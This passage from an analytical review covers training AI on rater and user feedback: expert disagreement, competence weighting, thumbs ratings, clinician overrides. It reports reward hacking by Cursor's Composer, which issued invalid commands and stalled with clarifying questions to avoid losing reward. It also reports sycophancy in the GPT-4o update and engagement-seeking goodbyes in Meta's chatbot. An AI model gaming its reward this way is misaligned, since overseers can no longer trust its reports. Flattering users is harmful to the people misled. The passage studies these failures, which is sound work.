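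Three raters are enough to show that certified psychiatrists can disagree this much after a careful briefing, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof". But a sample of three, all trained in the United States, is too small to estimate how common each view is among psychiatrists. The low agreement probably wasn't a fluke, though. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' behaviour was in simulated conversations, and their agreement was also low (ICC = 0.31).

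Clinicians can agree much more when a rubric settles the contested questions for them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians use a detailed rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations, most involving suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77. Under the rubric, failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI is "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, so a clinician with Expert C's view had to set it aside. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers, and they received feedback during the study. In a quarter of cases at least one of the three still disagreed, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

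The two studies used different scales and material, so the rubric may not explain all of the difference. As with Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech guidelines, agreement also doesn't show that the rubric is right.

### Lack of competence and difference in values

Raters may disagree because some know less or pay less attention, or because they want different things, and developers have to treat these two causes differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

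If the raters differ in competence and the question has a right answer, the developer should give more weight to those who are right more often. Suppose three people independently judge the warfarin answers. A pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the other two raters are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the pharmacist alone. The best weight for each rater is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. This gives the pharmacist a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the pharmacist outvotes the other two combined.

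No such weight exists for the disagreement between Experts A and C about disclaimers. To calculate one, the developer would need to know how often each expert is right, which requires a right answer. A developer who measured competence by agreement with other raters would give Expert C little weight for holding an unusual view. Averaging is itself a policy decision, as Jafari and colleagues point out, although it looks like a neutral calculation. The two experts' mean scores on boundaries were 3.8 and 2.1, and the midpoint of about 3 represents neither expert's standard.

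Someone therefore has to decide whose standard the system will follow. A company that runs a crisis line could choose psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. A general-purpose chatbot serves both people in crisis and people who are idly curious, so one approach won't suit all its users. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and storing it with each of their ratings. They also note that patients, caregivers and community health workers have relevant views. It isn't obvious why psychiatrists alone should decide what kind of help people get from a machine.

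Jafari and colleagues may be too quick to call the conflict over disclaimers irreducible, because part of it is about facts. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI could lead them to seek professional help, or it could make them feel rejected. Neither Expert A nor Expert C has had the feedback needed to learn from experience which effect to expect, so their disagreement may partly reflect different guesses rather than different values. A trial could measure the effect, and the result might bring their views closer together.

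| Cause of disagreement | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Some raters know less or are careless | A crowdworker doesn't know that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | Give more weight to competent raters |
| Nobody knows the facts | Psychiatrists guess how users react to disclaimers | An outcome check |
| Raters interpret the question differently | "Boundaries" means an explicit reminder to one rater and a referral to another | Clearer instructions |
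| Raters want different things | One puts more value on the user's independence, another on safety | A decision about whose judgment counts |

Ratings alone may not show which row applies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a set of labels is more consistent with one shared truth or with stable individual interpretations. A developer can use the test to decide whether to combine the labels or model raters separately, but not to decide which interpretation to adopt.

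### Estimating competence during training

Developers often don't know in advance which raters are competent. They can test raters on questions with known answers, or look at their qualifications, but it is also possible to estimate competence from the training data. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for questions with a fixed list of K possible answers. They treat each label as partly knowledge and partly a random guess:

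P(rater *i* picks *y*) = βᵢ M(*y*) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

M(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer *y*, and βᵢ is rater *i*'s expertise, from 0 for someone who guesses at random to 1 for a perfect expert. (The β in the Bradley–Terry formula is on a different scale, with no upper limit.) Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This requires a record of who gave each label, but not the correct answers.

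Suppose a rater chooses among four options and picks one that the model gives a 5% probability. If the rater's β is 0.9, the formula gives this choice a probability of 7%, of which 4.5 percentage points come from the knowledge term. The label therefore has 64% (4.5/7) of its normal effect on the model. If the rater's β is 0.1, the choice has a probability of 23%, nearly all of it from guessing, and the label has only 2% of its normal effect.

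The same choice also lowers the rater's β, because the model assigns the answer a lower probability than random guessing would. Raters gain influence if their labels fit the pattern the model is learning and lose it otherwise.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on three sets of real crowdsourced labels, covering personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. REALM was the most accurate method in all 12 comparisons and beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With one label per comment, a model trained with REALM to detect personal attacks was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. The gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary group of raters, because the researchers built each group from the most accurate and least accurate people in the dataset.

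In a fourth dataset, trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions in Reddit comments. REALM made almost no difference there, scoring between 0.2 points worse and 0.4 points better than the best alternative. This is expected, because the method relies on differences in competence between raters.

REALM's main weakness is that it measures raters' competence by their agreement with the model. If most raters share a mistake, the model may learn it, and the raters who disagree would then be rated as incompetent. In one simulated experiment with two-option questions, two of the three raters were wrong 90% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong. The largest model still reached 76% accuracy with REALM, compared with 26% with ordinary training. The wrong answers formed a pattern that fitted the labels better than the right answers did, so REALM probably avoided this problem because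 the model was already more likely to give the right answers. On a subject the model didn't know, REALM could have rated the wrong raters as the competent ones.

A preference pair also has two options, and REALM estimates expertise least well on two-option questions. In the two-option test with the medium-sized model, it gave the good rater an expertise of 0.28 instead of 0.9, while its estimates for good raters on questions with more options were between 0.81 and 0.99. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not train on preference pairs, and their largest model had 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, models raters' competence in preference data directly and reports that an algorithm that takes it into account loses less reward while it learns.

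The basic version of REALM gives each rater a single β, which fits poorly with fractionated expertise. It would give a cardiologist's labels on heart disease and skin disease the same weight. An extended version estimates a separate β for each task, which helps if the developer knows the boundaries between areas of expertise.

### Experts who know only part of the question

Some questions need more knowledge than any one person has. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from answers that only rule something out.

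Suppose a multiple-choice question has K options, each belonging to a different specialty. The developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out a random one of the K − 1 wrong options.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let *q* be how often the model has chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. If the model is right, this never happens. If it is wrong, it happens with probability 1/(K − 1). So

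q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four options (*K* = 4) and *q* = 0.1, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues use the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option, here 90%, and write the formula as (*K* − 1) × 0.9 − (*K* − 2), which also gives 70%.

The estimate is less precise than one based on the right answers. With 300 questions in this example, its standard error is 5.2 percentage points rather than 2.6, and matching the precision of the right answers would take almost four times as many labels. For a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options, it would take 71 times as many.

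The formula is correct only if specialists rule out wrong options at random, so the developer has to choose whom to ask. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they might pick an obviously wrong one that the model would also avoid. If they named the model's wrong answer one time in ten instead of one time in three, *q* would be 0.03, and a model that was 70% accurate would appear to be 91% accurate.

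Specialists also have to be right about their own fields. If each wrongly answered "no" to 10% of the cases in their field, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 64%. Rare or unusual cases are a particular concern, because a specialist may have had little chance to learn to recognise them.

Yin and colleagues tested the method with labels generated from known answers rather than labels from specialists. On abstracts of medical papers, the estimate from ruled-out options was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. They also used such labels to guide an automatic search for ways to combine calls to a language model, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. This shows that partial answers, if correct, can be used to improve a system as well as evaluate it.

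The method works only for questions with a fixed set of options and exactly one right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be turned into such questions, for example by asking engineers whether a bug comes from their part of a product. The method would not help with the disagreement over disclaimers, because Experts A and C don't each know part of an answer that both would accept.

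## Feedback from users of deployed products

A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply has to guess how it will affect the user, but the user knows what they wanted and may later find out whether the advice worked. Users' feedback also costs little to collect and comes from the people the product is for. But companies usually collect it soon after the reply, often from the few people who choose to react, and much of it shows only whether someone was pleased.

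### What each signal records

| Signal | What it shows | Who leaves it | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user liked the reply enough to react | A small minority | A friendly tone, or hearing what they hoped to hear |
| Thumbs-down | Something displeased the user | People annoyed enough to react | A justified refusal or an unwelcome fact |
| Follow-up complaint | What the user still wants | People who think another try is worthwhile | An unclear request, or a new wish |
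| Accepted suggestion | The user was willing to insert it | Nearly everyone who sees suggestions | Habit, haste, or a plan to edit it afterwards |
| Continued use | The user sent another message or came back | Everyone, without meaning to | A failed answer, loneliness or dependence |

Self-selection can hide which of two replies is better. Suppose 10,000 people see a flattering reply that satisfies half of them, and another 10,000 see a plain one that satisfies 80%. Flattery delights people, so 4% of those it satisfies press thumbs-up, compared with 1% of those satisfied by the plain reply. In both groups, 2% of dissatisfied people press thumbs-down. The flattering reply then gets 200 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and the plain one gets 80 and 40. The worse reply has more than twice as many thumbs-up, and 67% of the ratings are positive for both. More ratings wouldn't help, because the missing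 information is about the people who didn't react.

### Hearts, goodbyes and regret

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested training on a user reaction, the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

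Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, treating every message without one as a negative example. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests, but the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

Han and colleagues then trained new versions to score well on predicted hearts as well as on helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them, and with a larger weight, 28% more. They say the 28% gain maintained helpfulness and safety, but the version with the larger weight scored 16% lower on their helpfulness reward.

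That version also said goodbye too often, sometimes in every turn. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the share of such messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Per million replies, there were about 20,800 more goodbyes and 280 more hearts. The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts, since they would have raised the total by only about 2% if they still got hearts at twice the average rate. Most of the rest may have come from a more cheerful tone, the most visible change. People may well enjoy a cheerful chatbot, but the extra hearts aren't evidence that its answers are better.

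One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. If 50% of users with the lower rate stayed, for example, about 52% of those with the higher rate would. People who already like a product may both give hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that the replies with hearts made them stay.

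Users also approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe potential of each type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

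In about 50 instances, users sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have reflected this regret. Asking users later doesn't always reveal the problem. In about 50 other instances, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had validated and acted on them, and most still believed them when they described what they had done.

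Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher approval could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI. They also found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't tell whether people were using Claude differently or whether different people had started leaving feedback. Any company that tracks quality through volunteered ratings faces the same problem.

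### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too inclined to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

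The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains on several rewards at once, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary reward but loses by 2 points on the ratings reward. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it loses by 0.2, even though both replies' scores on each reward are unchanged.

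The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change, and called its explanation an early assessment. The case is therefore good evidence that thumbs ratings can favour agreeable replies, but not that they caused the whole problem.

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new model and the company compares their ratings, choices between replies and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. But this was a weak check on a model trained partly on users' ratings, because a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the A/B test.

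Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results look good. OpenAI recognised the problem in the two days after the release, when user feedback was also among the evidence it monitored.

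### Meta's character chatbots

Meta's developers had similar problems with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The team trained the main reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. They also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.

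In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing agreed well with the main reward model. Even so, Nie and colleagues decided not to optimise them directly through reinforcement learning, because they found four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and give it to the final answer. The thumbs models therefore favoured wordy answers over questions.
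- Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the models learned to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict ratings by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed before the reply.

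The last two biases can arise even if every rating is sincere. A model that has learned to recognise contented users is of little use for judging which of two replies would be better for the same user.

Nie and colleagues therefore used these predictions only as additional scores in *rejection sampling*, in which existing models generate several replies to each prompt and the developer trains on the highest-scoring ones. This method optimizes a flawed score less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because it only selects among replies that the models already generate.

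Version 12 failed in a different way. For each version, the team measured how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%).

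Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting: training had raised the reward model's score in ways that didn't carry over to real conversations. They cite the failure as another reason for caution with user signals, but they don't trace it to thumbs-up ratings. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, but that can't be the whole explanation, since depth had increased by 18.2% in version 11. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The exact limit is uncertain because it is based on only eight public releases. Watching for a gap is still sensible, because offline tests can reveal one before users see the model.

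The project succeeded by Meta's own standard. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth is how regularly people engage with the chatbots, and depth is how much they engage when they do.

Neither number measures whether users benefited. A lonely person who talks to a character for three hours every night raises depth whether the conversations help them or keep them from seeing friends. Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted Claude compulsively and dismissed other sources of support, and Meta's measures would count such people as highly engaged. Engagement data can be valid for Meta's stated goal of engagement. To learn whether users benefited, the developer would need a separate check, such as a measure of well-being some months later.

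### Whether written complaints help

A written complaint can be more informative than a thumbs-down because the user often says what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, and WildChat, which offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. The paper counts rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback. A developer who treats every further message as a sign of satisfaction would count both as successes.

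Praise wasn't always a sign of a good response. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

Liu and colleagues tested complaints as training data by having GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one set of replacements from the user's request alone and another after also seeing the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on each set. Models trained on the set written with the complaints scored higher on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short conversations, in three of four comparisons, for example 6.86 versus 6.38. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, they scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 versus 51.7.

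Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is useful and that AI judges overlook the improvement it brings. They had a language model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, it removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user instead of only inactive ones. The same model and a much smaller one then revised each answer, with and without simulated feedback.

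The large model corrected 95.6% of the answers when given feedback that explained how to fix the error, and 86.3% without feedback. The small model corrected 77.9% with this feedback and 42.7% without it. In a smaller test, telling the large model only that the answer was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, raised its rate to 89.7%. Real complaints from 1,000 conversations raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

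Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had an AI judge compare the two revisions in cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. For the large model, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints. They found that models were worse at judging answers whose errors they couldn't fix on their own. The judge also seemed to favour style changes over corrections.

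| | Liu and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does training on answers rewritten after complaints improve a model? | Does a complaint help a model repair that answer? |
| Feedback used | Real complaints detected by an AI model | Simulated complaints about planted errors, and real ones that an AI model considered relevant to everyone |
| Models trained | Two, with about 7 billion parameters each | None |
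| How they scored the result | An AI judge rated answers to new questions | An AI judge checked whether the revision addressed the complaint |

The two results are compatible, because a complaint can help fix one answer without being good training data for other people's questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The revised recipe suits that user, but a model trained to give it in response to the original request would give a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta. After they removed such complaints, only 47.9% of the real feedback remained.

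Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter. Their AI detector was also unreliable, correctly sorting messages into praise, complaints and no feedback only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. These problems could explain much of the poor result even if the judges were fair. Biased judges may have contributed, but only if the AI judge that scored both benchmarks missed improvements on WildBench and detected them on MT-Bench, which is possible because WildBench is harder.

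Don-Yehiya and colleagues' evidence is strongest for planted errors, where human annotators and the AI judge agreed well on whether a revision had fixed the problem (kappa = 0.81), but agreement was weak for real complaints (0.24). The judge also assessed whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The study convincingly shows that an accurate complaint can give a model information it would have missed. To test whether such complaints improve training, researchers could train a model on the filtered set and have people or programs check its answers to new questions.

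### Accepted and rejected code

Code suggestions largely avoid the self-selection of volunteered ratings, because the software records whether the programmer accepts each one. In September 2025, the company Cursor announced a new version of Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, trained on accepted and rejected suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

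0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty for rejections, training would give the model no incentive to withhold suggestions.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. That is an improvement, although it doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

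The acceptance rate can rise even when programmers accept fewer suggestions. GitHub reports that one update to its edit predictor raised the acceptance rate by 26.5% and reduced how often it showed suggestions by 24.5%. If the predictor had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions before and after the update, programmers accepted about 4% fewer in total. GitHub used acceptance to test this model but trained it with an AI grader.

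Users also delete some of the code they accept. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. In a user study in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), participants deleted an average of 12.9 characters per accepted suggestion from one assistant and 9.6 from another.

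Acceptance also depends on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits, the project and the editing environment help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. A model could therefore have a high acceptance rate because of who uses it. Randomly assigning models to users, as in an A/B test, avoids this problem.

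Cursor has also used feedback from users to train Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in an A/B test, its edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to exploit gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. At first Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs models had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, and neither reward depended on whether the user needed the question.

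These cases suggest when acceptance is good evidence that a suggestion was useful:

| Better evidence | Worse evidence |
|---|---|
| The programmer can read and understand the suggestion before accepting it | The programmer accepts long or unfamiliar code without checking it |
| The data include rejections, failures and cases where the model showed nothing | The developer discards some failures |
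| The responses are to the current model's suggestions | The responses are to an older model that made different suggestions |
| The developer also checks how much code remains and whether it passes tests | The developer counts only the moment of acceptance |

Training on fresh feedback can leave too little time to see how the code performs. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version of Tab and collect data for the next training step, and about five hours for a new version of Composer. This speed keeps the feedback relevant to the current model, but a security flaw may take months to appear. Until then, the flawed code stays in the project and looks like a success. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often but will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That feedback could be more informative, although users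 will have more code to check.

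## Clinicians' overrides as training data

Clinicians, like programmers, accept and reject software's suggestions as part of their work, but the consequences fall on a patient and can take months to appear. A clinician's override looks like unusually good feedback because it comes from a trained person who knows the patient and is responsible for the decision. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) may be the most explicit domain-specific account of how to use this feedback. It sets out which overrides should train a system, whose should count most, and what kind of clinic they should come from.

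Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, whose job advertisement *Head of Product* (2026) describes a platform for improving clinicians' performance, beginning with nurse practitioners. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that overrides reveal who needs support. Their April 2026 paper presents a framework but does not test it. The paper grew out of work on a single platform and reports no data from it. Its figures are illustrative, and they write that validation is "underway". They don't seem to have published any results by early December 2026.

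### One recommendation, three clinicians

The main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. An AI system recommends that the primary care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug first developed for diabetes that lowers the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26%. Guidelines treat these drugs as foundational therapy, according to *Adoption and diffusion of SGLT2 inhibitors among cardiologists in medicare part D*, so the recommendation is right unless something about this patient speaks against it. Three clinicians respond:

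- **Clinician A**, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts.
- **Clinician B**, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it alone. B overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist.
- **Clinician C**, also early in their career, accepts without thinking about it, as with 95% of recommendations.

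Only A's response is good evidence about the drug, although a simple count gives two votes for it and one against. If A accepts 90% of sound recommendations and 20% of unsound ones, A's acceptance multiplies the odds that a recommendation is sound by 4.5. C's acceptance doesn't change the odds if C accepts 95% of both kinds.

Clinicians like B are probably common. *Barriers to SGLT2 inhibitor prescribing in primary care* (Dattani, Purssell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 primary care professionals in England, mostly about kidney disease. About three quarters supported using the drugs in high-risk patients, but only 48% felt comfortable starting them, and the most common barrier was lack of experience (38.5%). Dattani and colleagues think the drugs are still new to primary care and that clear guidance would help. They don't see the lack of experience as a limit on clinicians' capability.

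### Override rates for older alerts

Earlier research mostly treated overrides as failures that should be reduced. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode 46% to 96% of these warnings. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug interactions. An override alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the doctor or the software was right.

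Many of the alerts that doctors override don't deserve much attention. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study chose those drugs because their alerts were expected to be irrelevant, so the figure is not typical. But a system trained on such overrides would mainly learn to stop showing irrelevant alerts, which is useful but doesn't require much expert judgment.

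Singh and colleagues argue that chronic diseases give better data, because the same clinician sees the same patients repeatedly and can learn what happened to them. They also argue that developers should sort overrides by cause before training on them.

### Five reasons for an override

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something the system doesn't | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the chart doesn't show it | The information the system has about patients |
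| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | An internist rejects the drug because potassium is 5.6 | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but can't act now | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing; exclude the override |
| Protocol | A rule of the clinic takes priority | A cardiologist has to approve the treatment | The information about the clinic |
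| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | Clinician B refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

Only the judgment override closely resembles an ordinary preference pair. If B's referral were treated as a preference pair, the system would learn that cardiologists should start the drug, when B may only need help with the first few patients.

Overrides can be hard to sort. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen et al., 2025) describes a trial of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times in primary care, and doctors had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode it 742 times (60%). In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of these overrides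 postponed a decision. If the developer classified all 650 as workflow, 88% of the overrides would contribute nothing to training.

The written comments fit the types better. One doctor noted that the patient had once had dangerous swelling from the recommended kind of drug, which is context if the system didn't have that information. Another thought the blood pressure was acceptable at the patient's age, which is judgment. A third wrote in capital letters that the alert was stopping them from starting a visit. The comment "Not PCP", meaning the commenter wasn't the patient's primary care doctor, doesn't fit any type well.

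The menu had no option for "I don't feel able to start this drug". Clinicians might hesitate to choose such an option even if it existed, because Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician's capability is low. A nurse practitioner who knows about the dashboard could avoid a low score by accepting more recommendations, which would make B's responses look like C's.

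Singh and colleagues would infer an override's type from clues such as how far the clinician's action departs from the recommendation, the clinician's past overrides, what capable colleagues do, and any stated reason. Reasons are often missing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found no recorded reason for 37.7% of overrides in two Saudi hospitals. The method therefore assigns each override a probability for every type instead of a single label.

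The system also has to find out what the clinician did afterwards. In Samal and colleagues' trial, doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed through the alert. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received an action it recommended, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors didn't see it. Samal and colleagues infer that the alert led some doctors to place the order elsewhere in the software. A developer who recorded only the response to the alert would count some of these cases as rejections.

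A third response is to modify the recommendation, for example by halving the dose. Singh and colleagues consider this the most informative response, because it shows that the clinician prefers the new version, that the original was nearly right, and which way it should change. Such modifications may be rare, however. Doctors in the blood pressure trial chose "will order different dose" in 11 of 1,243 cases.

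### Weighting clinicians by capability

To deal with clinicians like B, Singh and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula. The value R of an action now depends on the patient's state *s* and on the payment context *c*, meaning how the clinic earns its money. The clinician's consistency β depends on their capability κ, a number from 0 to 1 (not to be confused with Cohen's kappa). Each clinician has a separate κ for each clinical area, and it can change with experience. The probability that the clinician prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* is

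P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ(β(κ)[R(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)]), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

β₀ is above zero, so even the least capable clinician has some influence, and β₁ sets how much capability adds. If both are 1, a clinician with κ = 0.2 has a β of 1.2, and one with κ = 0.9 has a β of 1.9.

Nobody knows R or κ at the start, so training alternates between estimating each one. The developer first holds the reward model fixed and estimates κ from how well the model predicts each clinician's decisions. The developer then holds κ fixed and updates the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with higher κ. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

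### When most clinicians override a correct recommendation

This weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. If many clinicians avoid a treatment because they find it difficult, a system that learns from their overrides will stop recommending it, even though it is the right treatment. In the paper's example, 70% of clinicians override the correct recommendation because their capability is low (κ ≈ 0.2), while the capable 30% accept it. With equal weights, the reward model learns that referral is better. Singh and colleagues write that weighting by capability corrects this, but that depends on numbers they don't give.

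Let *x* be the amount by which the reward model prefers the drug to referral, and let β_H and β_L be the values for the capable and less capable groups. In the paper's training objective, β appears both inside the formula and as a weight in front of it. Training therefore looks for the *x* that maximises

0.3 β_H ln σ(β_H *x*) + 0.7 β_L ln σ(−β_L *x*).

At *x* = 0, where the model has no preference, the slope of this expression is ½(0.3β_H² − 0.7β_L²). The expression has a single peak, so the model ends up preferring the drug only if the slope there is positive. That requires

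β_H/β_L > √(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.53.

If β served only as a weight, or only inside the formula, the ratio would have to exceed 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Using β in both places lowers this threshold but doesn't eliminate it. The table gives the threshold for other majorities, along with how large β₁ must be if the capable group has a κ of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2.

| Share who override | β_H/β_L must exceed | β₁ must exceed |
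|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.22 | 0.34 β₀ |
| 70% | 1.53 | 0.89 β₀ |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.0 β₀ |
| 90% | 3.00 | 6.7 β₀ |

With β₀ = β₁ = 1, the ratio is 1.9/1.2, or 1.58, and the model recovers the right order when 70% of clinicians override, but not when 72% do. Singh and colleagues call the framework "robust to suppression bias by construction", but this holds only if the developer has chosen a β₁ large enough to outweigh the wrong majority.

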